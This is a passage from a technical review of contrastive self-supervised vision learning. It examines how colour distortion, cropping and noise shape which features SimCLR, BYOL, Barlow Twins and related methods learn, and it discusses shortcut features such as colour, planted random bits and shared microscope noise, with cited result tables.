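Chen, Luo and Li repeated the MNIST version of RandBit with a variational autoencoder, which has a different kind of objective. It compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the picture from that list. Adding random bits hardly changed how well its features could be used to recognise digits, even though the model was the same size as before. The random number doesn't help the network redraw a handwritten 7, so the network still had to store information about the 7. The test covers only MNIST, where the digit is most of what the network has to redraw, whereas a photograph also has a background.

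Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, propose an objective between matching and rebuilding. They want the encoder's output $f(x_2)$ for one view to contain everything in that view that helps to predict the other view, $x_1$. In symbols,

$$p(x_1 \mid x_2) = p(x_1 \mid f(x_2))$$

Once you know $f(x_2)$, seeing $x_2$ wouldn't improve your prediction. A shared random number alone can't satisfy this condition, because it gives no information about the rest of the picture.

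To enforce the condition, Wang and colleagues need to check that two distributions are equal. Their test uses pairs of samples, with $X$ drawn from the first distribution and $X'$ drawn independently from the second. If the distributions are the same, $X$ and $X'$ are interchangeable, so the average of $X' - X$ over pairs with the same midpoint is zero, whatever the midpoint. They prove the converse too, and extend the result to conditional distributions like the ones above. A second network estimates the average difference, and training pushes that average towards zero.

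They tested this by adding a random patch to the top left corner of every picture, different for each picture but shared by its two views. The patch covered a ninth of the area. They compared their method with SimCLR and with a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The figures are percentages in linear evaluation:

| Method | STL-10, clean | STL-10, with patch | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, with patch |
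|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8 | 52.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| SimCLR | 70.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.5 | 56.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

With the patch, SimCLR's accuracy fell to exactly chance level on both datasets and on a third, TinyImageNet. The patch hardly affected the other two methods, but they were much less accurate than SimCLR on clean pictures.

The set-up put SimCLR at a disadvantage. The crops kept at least 80% of each picture, so the patch nearly always appeared in both views. SimCLR's usual crops can be as small as 8% of the picture and would often miss the corner. There was no colour distortion, and both SimCLR and the new method used an encoder with only three convolutional layers, which is why even the clean ImageNet scores are so low.

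The zero-flow encoder doesn't remove the shortcut. Pictures rebuilt from its outputs show the patch and much of the rest of the scene, whereas those rebuilt from SimCLR's outputs show only the patch. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave each greyscale picture of clothing a random colour, and their encoder still represented the garment's shape. The method is meant to keep everything the views share, but its output has limited room, so an abundant but useless shared feature could still take up space that a useful one needs.

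### Fisher contrastive learning

Wu and colleagues, whose definition of suppression came up earlier, replace the contrastive loss with a much older idea from statistics. Fisher's discriminant analysis looks for measurements that vary a lot between groups and little within them. Here each photograph is a group, and its members are its two views. In the simplest case, where the outputs vary independently, the score to maximise is

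$$J = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{w_j + \lambda}$$

where $b_j$ is how much output $j$ varies between photographs, $w_j$ is how much it varies between views of the same photograph, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each output contributes separately. A network that has already separated all the photographs using colour can therefore still raise its score by using another output for shape, whereas the contrastive loss would have little left to gain.

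Wu and colleagues prove that the best encoder recovers a chosen set of features, provided that its outputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that those features are clearly more consistent between views than all the others. But a planted feature can meet these conditions better than a natural one. Suppose each image contains seven planted random bits, each written as +1 or −1. Multiplying the bits in each non-empty subset gives 127 different signals, all uncorrelated and all identical in both views. An encoder with 127 outputs could reach the highest possible score using only these signals and nothing else in the image. A real network might not find such combinations, but the theorem does not rule them out. Wu and colleagues also note in their supplement that, without the condition on the outputs, an encoder can exploit perfect agreement between the two views more simply, because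 the score then grows without limit as the outputs get larger.

The experiments are encouraging but small. In a simulation, two inputs determined the class and sixteen were irrelevant. Each view added a little noise to every input, so the irrelevant inputs still helped to match the two views. In a single reported run, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% accuracy with the Fisher method and 58.0% with SimCLR.

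In the other test, Wu and colleagues trained encoders on unlabelled microscope images of white blood cells, then trained them further on 82 patients to distinguish acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a rare cancer, from related leukaemias. On 24 new patients, the Fisher method correctly classified 18 and SimCLR 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The encoders started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the augmentations included colour jitter, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method would resist a colour shortcut when training from scratch.

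### How similar is natural colour to a planted feature?

The planted-feature tests show that SimCLR's objective can make a network neglect features that it could have learned. As *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* notes, the early studies showed this by manipulating the inputs, and applying the result to ordinary photographs is a matter of judgement. Chen, Luo and Li do apply it, describing colour distribution and object class as competing features and attributing the poor results of training without colour distortion to this competition. They also concede that their datasets are not fully realistic.

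Natural colour has some of the properties that make planted features so damaging. Crops of a photograph tend to have similar colours, and in Trifeature a network can detect colour with almost no training. But colour is a weaker shortcut in other ways. The bits in RandBit are always identical in both views, whereas two crops of a photograph can differ in colour. The experimenters also chose bits and digits unrelated to the objects, while colour often helps identify what a photograph shows.

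The accuracy scores are consistent with natural colour being a weaker shortcut than planted random bits. Random bits can leave a network with no useful features of the photograph, but SimCLR with cropping alone still reaches 33.1% on ImageNet. Colour alone is unlikely to account for a score that high across 1,000 classes. If natural colour suppresses other features, it does so only partly, perhaps like a planted number that has fewer bits and sometimes differs between the two views.

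None of these experiments was designed to vary how often the two views share the planted feature. One could tint the views with random colours, using the same tint for both views of a photograph in, say, 50%, 80% or 100% of cases. Comparing the resulting accuracies with the score for cropping alone would roughly indicate how strong a shortcut natural colour provides.

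## Which features are learned when cropping and colour distortion are combined?

Networks trained with both augmentations learn features that are much better for recognising objects than those learned with either augmentation alone. The features also contain information about texture, lighting and position, and some about colour. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that colour distortion weakens one easy way of matching views, and that the network then uses whatever else the views share.

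Some researchers claim more, including Zini and colleagues, who write that the standard distortion forces a network to match views "mainly using shape/texture information". Torralba and Weiss are more cautious. They consider it one of the mysteries of contrastive learning that such low-level alterations lead to features nearly as good as those learned from labels.

### Noise that differs between the views

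Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that augmentation can change which features a network learns. They worked with artificial pictures of the form

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

Each column of $M$ is a pattern that stands for a feature we want the network to learn, and $z$ lists which patterns the picture contains. Nearly all entries of $z$ are 0 and the rest are 1 or −1, so a picture has only a few patterns, but each pattern appears in many pictures. The term $\xi$ is random noise that covers every pixel and differs in every picture. In total, the noise is much stronger than the patterns.

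If the two views are identical copies, a network can easily match them by their noise, which is strong and practically unique to each picture. Wen and Li prove that a network with one hidden layer then reaches a loss close to zero while its outputs depend almost entirely on the noise. A linear classifier can do nothing useful with those outputs.

A random mask then assigns a random half of the pixels to one view and the other half to the other view, with all values doubled to make up for the missing ones. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and contains one pattern, which adds or subtracts 0.01 at each pixel, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measured by the sum of squares, the noise is 100 times as strong as the pattern. But a detector that multiplies each pixel by the pattern's value there and adds up the results gives about 1 in each view, with a typical error of 0.14, so the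 pattern can be detected in both views. A detector unrelated to any pattern picks up only noise, and because the views have no pixels in common, its two readings are independent, whereas they would be identical without the mask.

Wen and Li call this feature decoupling. They prove that gradient descent with the mask learns the patterns and largely ignores the noise, although they adjust some of the network's settings by hand during training to simplify the proof.

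The theorem uses a mask to represent cropping and doesn't cover colour distortion. The noise in the model is independent from pixel to pixel, so one half of the picture gives no information about the noise in the other half, whereas crops of the same image tend to share colours. The general principle that a network stops relying on whatever the augmentation makes inconsistent should still apply to colour.

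Wen and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10 did include colour. They made images of the patterns that the trained networks' units respond to. Without augmentation, these looked meaningless. With cropping alone, some useful features appeared, along with dense mixtures of colours. By their description, adding jitter and greyscale conversion removed only some of these mixtures, but edges and shapes became much clearer. Unlike the SimCLR paper's histograms, these images show what a network trained with cropping alone has learned from ordinary pictures. But Wen and Li didn't measure how much colour was left after colour distortion was added.

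### What stays the same can be recovered

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what an ideal encoder would learn from any given augmentation. They divide the hidden causes of a picture into content, which the augmentation never changes, and style, which it may change. Their Theorem 4.4 concerns an encoder $g$ that minimises

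$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an altered copy of $x$ and $H$ is entropy. As in the earlier formula for infinitely many negatives, the first term rewards agreement between the views and the second rewards outputs that spread out evenly.

If the encoder has exactly as many outputs as the content has dimensions, the best encoder recovers all of the content and none of the style. Any output that depended on style would sometimes differ between the views, and the encoder could not fill the output space evenly if it dropped part of the content.

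This seems to contradict the result by Robinson and colleagues, in which an ideal encoder could output colour and discard shape. The results differ because Robinson and colleagues assumed that each feature could fill the whole output by itself, whereas here the output has just enough room for everything the views share. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an encoder with too few outputs learned only a mixture of the content, and one with too many also encoded some style.

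The theorem needs strong assumptions. A picture must determine its hidden causes exactly, those causes must vary continuously, and every aspect of style must have some chance of changing. It also assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best possible encoder.

"Content" here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not it is meaningful. If cropping is the only augmentation and the crops are large enough, the background colour is content, and so is a watermark that appears in every crop. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make this point, and suggest that SimCLR recognises objects well because an object's class is content under its augmentations. But cropping alone normally leaves the class unchanged too, so the theorem doesn't explain why adding colour distortion helps so much.

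They tested this on Causal3DIdent, which contains computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. The researchers know each object's position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. They trained a ResNet-18 with a SimCLR-style loss and only eight outputs, then tried to predict each property from those outputs. In the table, the figure for class is the share of pictures classified correctly, and guessing would give 0.14. The other figures are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction explains.

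| Augmentation | Class | Object hue | Background hue | Object position | Spotlight position | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

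With small crops alone, the background hue could be predicted perfectly from the outputs, but nothing else could, and class predictions were no better than guessing. This is an extreme form of the colour shortcut, and the images made the shortcut easy because their designers varied the background colour at random from picture to picture. Most photographs don't have a single background hue.

Adding colour distortion nearly eliminated the background hue from the outputs and raised class accuracy to almost 100%. The remaining score of 0.3 for object hue probably comes from the other properties, since an object's hue in this dataset depends partly on its class. Generating the second view with new hues instead of distorting the picture also gave a score of 0.30.

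von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the combination isolates class "as the sole content variable". Their own figures don't quite support this. With colour distortion added to large crops, rotation went from 0.02 to 0.74. With small crops, the position of the spotlight went from 0.00 to 0.93. The dataset's designers chose the spotlight's position independently of the object, so nobody could work it out from the class. Once colour stopped being a reliable clue, the network learned to recognise the objects, but it also learned where the lamp was.

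### Why the two augmentations work better together

Cui and colleagues explain the combination without referring to shortcuts. Their pixel-by-pixel calculation, described earlier, divides a picture of a car into areas such as the windscreen and wheels.

In their account, cropping helps because a small crop often falls inside one area. A crop that shows only part of a wheel has a good match in most pictures of cars. A larger crop may show a wheel, some bodywork and some road, in an arrangement that no crop of the other picture reproduces. The upper limit on the average mismatch is then

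$$2\sigma + \Delta\mu\sqrt{m}$$

where $\sigma$ is again the variation of colours within an area, $m$ is the number of pixels outside the crop's largest area, and $\Delta\mu$ is how far the typical colour of those pixels is from that of the largest area. Recolouring halves only the first term.

Take an invented case with crops of 32 by 32 pixels, $\sigma = 3.2$ and $\Delta\mu = 0.5$, where a quarter of the larger crop's pixels lie outside its main area:

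| | Crop covers two areas | Crop covers one area |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| Distorted colours | 11.2 | 3.2 |

Colour distortion reduces the mismatch by 3.2 in both columns, which is half the mismatch for the small crop but only about a fifth for the larger one. Its relative effect is therefore bigger when cropping has already reduced the mismatch, but in absolute terms the two reductions just add. The calculation gives a reason why each augmentation helps, but little reason why they should reinforce each other.

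It also rests on several simplifications. Every pixel belongs to exactly one labelled area, and random changes to the brightness of each colour channel stand in for the full colour distortion. The average output over all of a picture's views must equal the output for the original picture. Most doubtful is the assumption that similar pixels lead to similar outputs:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

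for some constant $c$. For a trained ResNet this constant could be very large, in which case the bound means little. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity, since moving a striped object by a few pixels can change almost every value.

The matching also occurs across classes. Cui and colleagues illustrate their areas with a car and a truck, which both have wheels. Recolouring brings crops of the two kinds of wheel closer together. The distance terms in their error bound cover only pictures of the same class, so only the contrastive loss can reflect any confusion between cars and trucks.

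### Colour is still there

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether SimCLR's full training erases colour. As in their rotation test, they trained small networks on either $h$ or $z$, here to tell whether a view was in colour or grey. Guessing gives 80% accuracy because the program converts one view in five to grey. They also added noise and Sobel filtering to the training augmentations and ran similar tests for each. The last column shows how much of the improvement over guessing remains after the head.

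| Prediction | Guessing | From $h$ | From $z$ | Improvement remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or grey | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 90% |
| Original or noisy | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 | 19% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 | 14% |

Even from $z$, on which the loss acts directly, a network can tell colour views from grey ones with 97.4% accuracy, whereas no network could have beaten 80% if training had made them indistinguishable. This is surprising because about a third of positive pairs consist of one colour and one grey view, and the loss rewards matching outputs for them. The head removed most of the information about noise and Sobel filtering, but little of the information about whether a view was in colour.

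The test shows only that the outputs contain some trace of whether a view has colour, and a faint trace may be enough to produce the result. It doesn't show that the outputs record which colours are present. Chen and colleagues also used a head with 2,048 outputs for these tests instead of the usual 128, and a narrower head might drop more.

Zini and colleagues counted the units in the encoder's last layer that respond much more strongly to a coloured picture than to a grey copy of it. The standard distortion left far fewer of these units than Planckian Jitter, their gentler alternative based on natural lighting. Leaving out the greyscale conversion brought many of them back.

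Losing colour information can reduce accuracy on some tasks. Zini and colleagues trained SimSiam on CIFAR-100 and tested it on photographs of flowers shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy was 30.0% with the standard distortion, 36.5% with no colour changes and 42.8% with Planckian Jitter. On CIFAR-100 itself, the standard distortion was much better than either alternative. It was also slightly better for flowers at 224 by 224 pixels (93.2% compared with 90.3%), perhaps because petals are then large enough to recognise by shape and texture.

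### Texture takes over more than shape does

If a network can't rely on colour, it might use an object's surface texture or the shape of its outline. Both help to identify objects, so accuracy alone doesn't show which it uses. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used pictures in which the two conflict, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant's skin. They measured shape bias, which is the percentage of pictures a network classified by shape, out of those it classified by either shape or texture.

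Random cropping and colour distortion had opposite effects on shape bias. In a ResNet-50 trained with labels, switching from central to random crops lowered shape bias from 28.4% to 19.5%, and it also fell in three other architectures. Hermann and colleagues suggest that random crops often cut through an object's outline, which makes shape a less reliable clue than texture. Adding colour distortion to the random crops raised shape bias to 25.8%. Blur raised it by about as much, and noise raised it more.

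SimCLR's ResNet-50, trained with the full recipe, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary network trained with labels. But a network trained with labels on SimCLR's augmentations scored 40.4%, so the increase seems to come from the augmentations rather than the contrastive loss. SimCLR still classified most of the test pictures by texture rather than shape.

The same experiments included Exemplar, an older method that also trains a network to give similar outputs for views of the same picture. It used random crops and converted two-thirds of the views to grey. Its ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 14.4%, lower than that of the ordinary network trained with labels. The comparison is rough because Exemplar has a different loss and was much less accurate than SimCLR. Still, it shows that a network can become more dependent on texture when colour is no longer a reliable clue.

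Hermann and colleagues had to make cropping gentler to shift networks towards shape. When they trained with labels, colour distortion, blur and noise together gave a shape bias of 36.1%. Raising the smallest allowed crop from 8% to 64% of the picture increased it to 48.7%, and stronger augmentation and longer training increased it to 62.2%. Over the course of these changes, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Even networks that mostly answered by texture held information about shape, as linear classifiers could use their inner layers to identify the shape fairly well in pictures where shape and texture conflicted.

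Zhuang tested shape alone with 261 silhouettes cut from CIFAR-10 images. A network trained with labels classified 60.9% of them correctly, compared with 56.7% for SimSiam, 55.2% for MoCo and 46.7% for SimCLR. Zhuang concludes that contrastive features contain less information about shape than supervised features do, and attributes this to the lack of an augmentation that changes shapes as strongly as jitter changes colours.

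Much of the gap in silhouette scores may be unrelated to shape, because the network trained with labels was also more accurate on ordinary pictures. Its silhouette score was 64% of its normal accuracy, compared with 64% for SimSiam, 63% for MoCo and 53% for SimCLR, so only SimCLR did unusually badly. SimSiam, MoCo and SimCLR all depend on strong colour augmentation, so the augmentation is unlikely to explain SimCLR's result.

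### Augmentations that destroy useful information

Colour distortion can help even though it damages a feature that some tasks need. In *Feature Dropout* (2022), Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues argue that augmentations normally work this way. They reject the common view that good augmentations must preserve everything relevant to the label, a view that Tian and colleagues state in terms of information.

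Part of their argument is that a network trained with brightness changes can't have become completely insensitive to them and still be useful. If its output never changed with brightness, every picture would get the same output as a black one, because repeated darkening eventually turns any picture black. Similarly, researchers who wanted features that ignore hue could simply convert every picture to grey, but they usually don't, because colour helps with many tasks.

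Tamkin and colleagues suggest that augmentations instead hide a feature some of the time, so that the network can't depend on it alone. They tested this with a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter pictures so as to make matching as hard as possible. A fixed budget limits the total change to each picture. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added shape, digit or letter, and measured accuracy for both the original object and the addition:

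| Addition | Object, standard augmentations | Object, viewmaker | Addition, standard augmentations | Addition, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 84.5 | – | – |
| Shape | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digit | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| Letter | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

The viewmaker often made the digits unreadable by drawing over them. Yet the network trained on these views recognised digits better than one trained with SimCLR's standard augmentations, and it was over ten points better at recognising the objects. The viewmaker did slightly worse on plain CIFAR-10 pictures, so its views weren't better in general. When letters replaced the digits, it improved recognition of the letters but not of the objects.

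Their theorem describes a simple linear version of this, in which each feature $k$ has a correlation $\alpha_k$ between the two views. If noise lowers one feature's correlation, the next step of gradient descent brings the network closer to each of the other features than it would have without the noise. This holds if the network has already partly learned the noisy feature, has not yet learned the other one well, and has small weights. Noise in the easy feature probably has this effect because it partly restores the fading pull described earlier.

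This fits SimCLR's colour distortion quite well. Most pairs still have colour in both views, so colour remains useful some of the time, which may be why training doesn't erase it. The evidence is limited, since the experiments used three sets of altered pictures and one of sounds, and the theorem covers one training step of a linear model. Under the theorem, noise in one feature speeds up the learning of any other feature that meets the conditions, whether it is useful, like the shape of a spaniel, or useless, like the position of a lamp.

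## Do methods without negative examples take the same shortcut?

Some methods without negative examples appear to take the same shortcut, though not all to the same degree. BYOL, which uses no negatives, loses much less accuracy than SimCLR when trained without colour distortion. But Barlow Twins, which also uses no negatives, depends on its augmentations much as SimCLR does. Removing negatives is therefore not enough to prevent the shortcut, and another part of BYOL's design may matter more.

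### How BYOL works

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. It trains an online network to predict what a second network, the target network, outputs for the other view of the same photograph. Both have an encoder and a projection head, and the online network also has a predictor, a small extra network that makes the guess. Training adjusts only the online network's weights, $\theta$. After each step, the target network's weights, $\xi$, move slightly towards them:

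$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With $m = 0.99$, the target network keeps about 37% of its old weights after 100 steps, so it is a smoothed and slightly outdated copy of the online network. The loss is $2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(q, z')$, where $q$ is the prediction and $z'$ is the target network's output, and it contains no negative examples.

A network could bring this loss to zero by giving every picture the same output. BYOL doesn't do this in practice, but it needs both its predictor and its target network to avoid it. When Grill and colleagues removed either one, accuracy fell below 1%.

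### BYOL and SimCLR with fewer augmentations

Grill and colleagues trained BYOL and their own reproduction of SimCLR for 300 passes over ImageNet, altering both views. The figures are linear evaluation accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Augmentations | BYOL | SimCLR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 72.5 | 67.9 | 4.6 |
| Full recipe without jitter | 71.8 | 63.7 | 8.1 |
| Full recipe without greyscale | 70.3 | 61.9 | 8.4 |
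| Full recipe without either | 63.4 | 45.7 | 17.7 |
| Crop and colour distortion | 70.7 | 64.2 | 6.5 |
| Crop and blur | 61.1 | 41.7 | 19.4 |
| Crop only | 59.4 | 40.3 | 19.1 |

SimCLR loses 41% of its accuracy and BYOL loses 18% when cropping is the only augmentation kept. Most of the difference comes from removing colour distortion. Adding it back to cropping raises accuracy by 23.9 points for SimCLR and 11.3 for BYOL, while adding blur instead raises it by less than two points for either. BYOL therefore still depends heavily on colour distortion, though about half as much as SimCLR does.

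Removing only the jitter or only the greyscale conversion does little harm because each can partly substitute for the other. At SimCLR's usual probabilities, jitter alone changes the colours of at least one view in 96% of pairs, and greyscale conversion alone turns exactly one view grey in about a third of pairs. Either makes colour an unreliable clue. The two views always keep their original colours only when both augmentations are removed.

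Removing jitter lowers SimCLR's accuracy by 4.2 points and removing greyscale lowers it by 6.0, but removing both lowers it by 22.2. For BYOL, the drops are 0.7, 2.2 and 9.1 points. In both methods, the combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate ones, and BYOL's drops are all smaller, as one would expect if BYOL also used the colour shortcut but relied on it less. This doesn't prove that it does, since jitter and greyscale could also replace each other in making different pictures of the same class look more alike.

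How well BYOL tolerates missing jitter depends on the set-up. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Addepalli, Bhogale and colleagues (2022) trained BYOL on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. Without jitter, its accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 89.3% to 85.9%, compared with 0.7 points on ImageNet. When they also trained the network to predict how a picture had been rotated, a task where colour should be little help, removing jitter made less difference.

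### Why BYOL might keep more than colour

Grill and colleagues accept the colour-histogram explanation for SimCLR, but argue that BYOL's online network has to predict the target network's whole output. Training therefore encourages the online network to keep any information the target network has, even if colour alone would identify the photograph.

Their analysis makes this more precise. Suppose the predictor is as good as possible, and ignore the rescaling of outputs to length 1. If $z$ is the online network's output before the predictor, the average loss is then

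$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(z'_i \mid z)$$

This is the variation in the target network's outputs that remains once you know $z$. Throwing away part of $z$ can never reduce it.

In an invented example, the target network outputs two unrelated numbers, one for colour and one for shape. Each number has a variance of 1 and is the same for both views. The loss is 1 if the online network keeps only colour and 0 if it also keeps shape. In SimCLR, keeping shape as well would barely lower the loss if colour already separated all the photographs in the batch.

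But if the target network outputs only colour, an online network that keeps only colour also has a loss of 0. The argument therefore explains why features stay, but not why new ones would appear. Grill and colleagues suggest that the online network picks up new features through randomness in training, and that the target network then acquires them.

The starting weights may also supply some useful features. Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of another network whose random weights were never updated. The trained network reached 18.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while the random one scored 1.4%. A very poor target can therefore lead to a better representation, which BYOL can then use as its next target.

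The accuracy figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Unlike SimCLR, BYOL uses no negatives and has a predictor and an averaged target network. Any of these differences could make it more robust. Grill and colleagues only suspect that the lack of negatives is one of the main reasons.

Bootstrap Your Own Latent reports results for versions between SimCLR and BYOL, but only with the full set of augmentations. Adding a target network to SimCLR raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 70.7%, while adding a predictor instead lowered it to 69.1%. Putting negatives back into BYOL gave 72.7% after the temperature was retuned, about the same as BYOL's usual 72.5%. Negatives therefore needn't harm BYOL when colour distortion is present, but these results don't show what would happen with cropping alone.

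### Barlow Twins and the RandBit test

Barlow Twins provides a useful comparison because it has no negatives, no predictor and no averaged target network. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation $C_{ij}$, across a batch, between output $i$ for the first views and output $j$ for the second views. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

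where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is low when each output agrees between the two views. The second is low when different outputs are uncorrelated, so that they don't all repeat the same information.

Zbontar and colleagues started with BYOL's augmentation settings and removed augmentations step by step. They report that their method was not robust to this, "like SimCLR but unlike BYOL". With small batches the method behaved more like BYOL, as its accuracy hardly changed at a batch size of 256, whereas SimCLR's fell by about four points. A method that doesn't need SimCLR's large supply of negatives can therefore still need its augmentations.

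This may be because the formula's second term spreads out the information in the outputs, much as negatives do in SimCLR, but neither loss restricts what that information is about. A network can satisfy both terms using only a picture's colours if it can compute enough uncorrelated signals from them. Zbontar and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage because it gives researchers more control over what the network learns to ignore.

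*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* mentions preliminary experiments in which BYOL also suffered from feature suppression on RandBit, where both views contain the same random number in extra channels. The paper gives no figures and leaves a proper study of methods without negatives to future work, so it isn't clear whether BYOL did any better than SimCLR.

The result is still evidence against a strong version of the explanation by Grill and colleagues, in which BYOL would keep learning about the picture even when a shared clue was enough to identify it. A weaker version could be true, because the random number might dominate the target network's output from early in training and leave the online network little else to predict.

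### When the shared clue is noise

*Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation* (Patil and Wang, 2026) compares five methods on a different shortcut. Microscope images contain random noise, and two views cut from the same image share that noise wherever they overlap. Patil and Wang argue that a network can use the shared noise to match the views. They tested this on 32,266 images of single cells, using linear evaluation to measure how well each representation distinguished seven stages of the cell cycle.

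Their remedy, SEANA, gives each view its own noise:

1. Learn a brightness curve that makes the noise about equally strong in dark and bright areas.
2. Apply the curve and estimate the noise-free image with an existing denoising network.
3. Add fresh random noise to each view separately.
4. Reverse the brightness curve.

The table also includes tests of the separate parts. "Denoising only" leaves out the fresh noise, and "no curve" adds fresh noise without first adjusting the brightness. The scores are averages over three runs.

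| Method | Negatives | Averaged network | Ordinary training | Denoising only | Fresh noise, no curve | SEANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Yes | No | 46.9 | 47.3 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| MoCo v2 | Yes | Yes | 71.5 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 75.1 |
| BYOL | No | Yes | 63.4 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 75.7 |
| VICReg | No | No | 46.8 | 46.1 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| LeJEPA | No | No | 47.5 | 47.6 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

VICReg, a relative of Barlow Twins, keeps its outputs varied and uncorrelated. LeJEPA instead pushes the distribution of its outputs towards a bell shape.

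The best and worst methods were almost 25 points apart with ordinary training, but all five were within 1.3 points of one another with SEANA. This suggests that the methods differed mainly in how much the shared noise harmed them, and less in how well they could learn about cells.

Denoising alone, however, made almost no difference to SimCLR, VICReg or LeJEPA. If shared noise were the whole problem, removing it should help about as much as replacing it with fresh noise. The denoiser may leave traces of the original noise. The fresh noise may also hide other fine details that the two views share, in which case the shortcut isn't only noise. Patil and Wang suggest that denoising removes random variation between views that the training needs.

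They also measured directly how much the representations depend on noise. They trained BYOL, SimCLR and VICReg on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial noise, then gave each network eight noisy versions of every clean test picture. With strong Gaussian noise, an average of 11.5% of the variation in the representations came from the noise. SEANA reduced this to 6.3%. Training with independent noise in each view therefore made the networks less sensitive to noise, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

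### Could the averaged network be what helps?

In the microscopy results, only MoCo v2 and BYOL did well with ordinary training. Both have an averaged network, but only MoCo v2 uses negatives. The three methods without an averaged network all scored below 48%, whether or not they used negatives. Barlow Twins, which is also sensitive to missing augmentations, has no averaged network either. SimCLR also lacks one, and it did far worse than MoCo v2 at recognising the objects in the CIFAR-MNIST test described earlier.

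The robustness may come from the averaged network and not from the absence of negatives, though none of these studies set out to test this hypothesis. One possible reason is that an averaged network changes slowly. In SimCLR, each training step changes the outputs for both views, so they can quickly converge on an easy feature. In BYOL and MoCo v2, the online network has to match outputs that still partly reflect what it computed earlier, which may slow the loss of other features.

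This differs from the explanation by Grill and colleagues, which relies on the network being trained to predict the target network's whole output. MoCo v2's contrastive loss only requires the network to distinguish the right output from the negatives.

Other results from Patil and Wang give the hypothesis mixed support. They trained the same five methods on pregnancy ultrasound scans and measured F1, a score that combines the share of each type of image that a classifier finds with how often its labels are correct. BYOL and MoCo v2, the two methods with averaged networks, scored 71.1 and 69.1, while the other three scored between 65.4 and 67.4. SEANA raised the scores of BYOL and MoCo v2 by one point or less, and the other scores by 1.8 to 5.4 points.

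The CIFAR-10 experiments with artificial noise don't fit this explanation. Patil and Wang compared ordinary training, where both views share the same noise, with an ideal case where each view of the clean picture gets independent noise. Across six noise conditions, independent noise improved BYOL by an average of 16.6 points, SimCLR by 18.5 and VICReg by 15.0, so shared noise harmed BYOL about as much as the other two. The RandBit results don't fit well either, since BYOL also suffered and MoCo's memory mechanism, which relies on an averaged encoder, didn't prevent the problem.

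The microscopy comparison may also be confounded, because Patil and Wang used a software library's default augmentations for each method, and these may differ in ways that affect noise. For example, BYOL's original recipe blurs its two views with different probabilities. Blurring one view more than the other would make their noise harder to match, regardless of the target network.

An averaged network can also be a weakness. When Patil and Wang added fresh noise without the brightness curve, BYOL's accuracy fell by 17 points and MoCo v2's by 3, while the other methods improved by more than 25. BYOL also failed under strong fresh noise that SimCLR and VICReg still handled well.

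A direct test would train the intermediate versions of SimCLR and BYOL with cropping alone. If the hypothesis is right, giving SimCLR an averaged target network should make it less dependent on colour distortion, and removing BYOL's should make it more dependent. BYOL can learn without averaging if its predictor learns fast enough. Grill and colleagues reached 66.6% accuracy with the full recipe by making the predictor learn ten times as fast as the rest of the network.

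## Is colour distortion still needed with more data and larger models?

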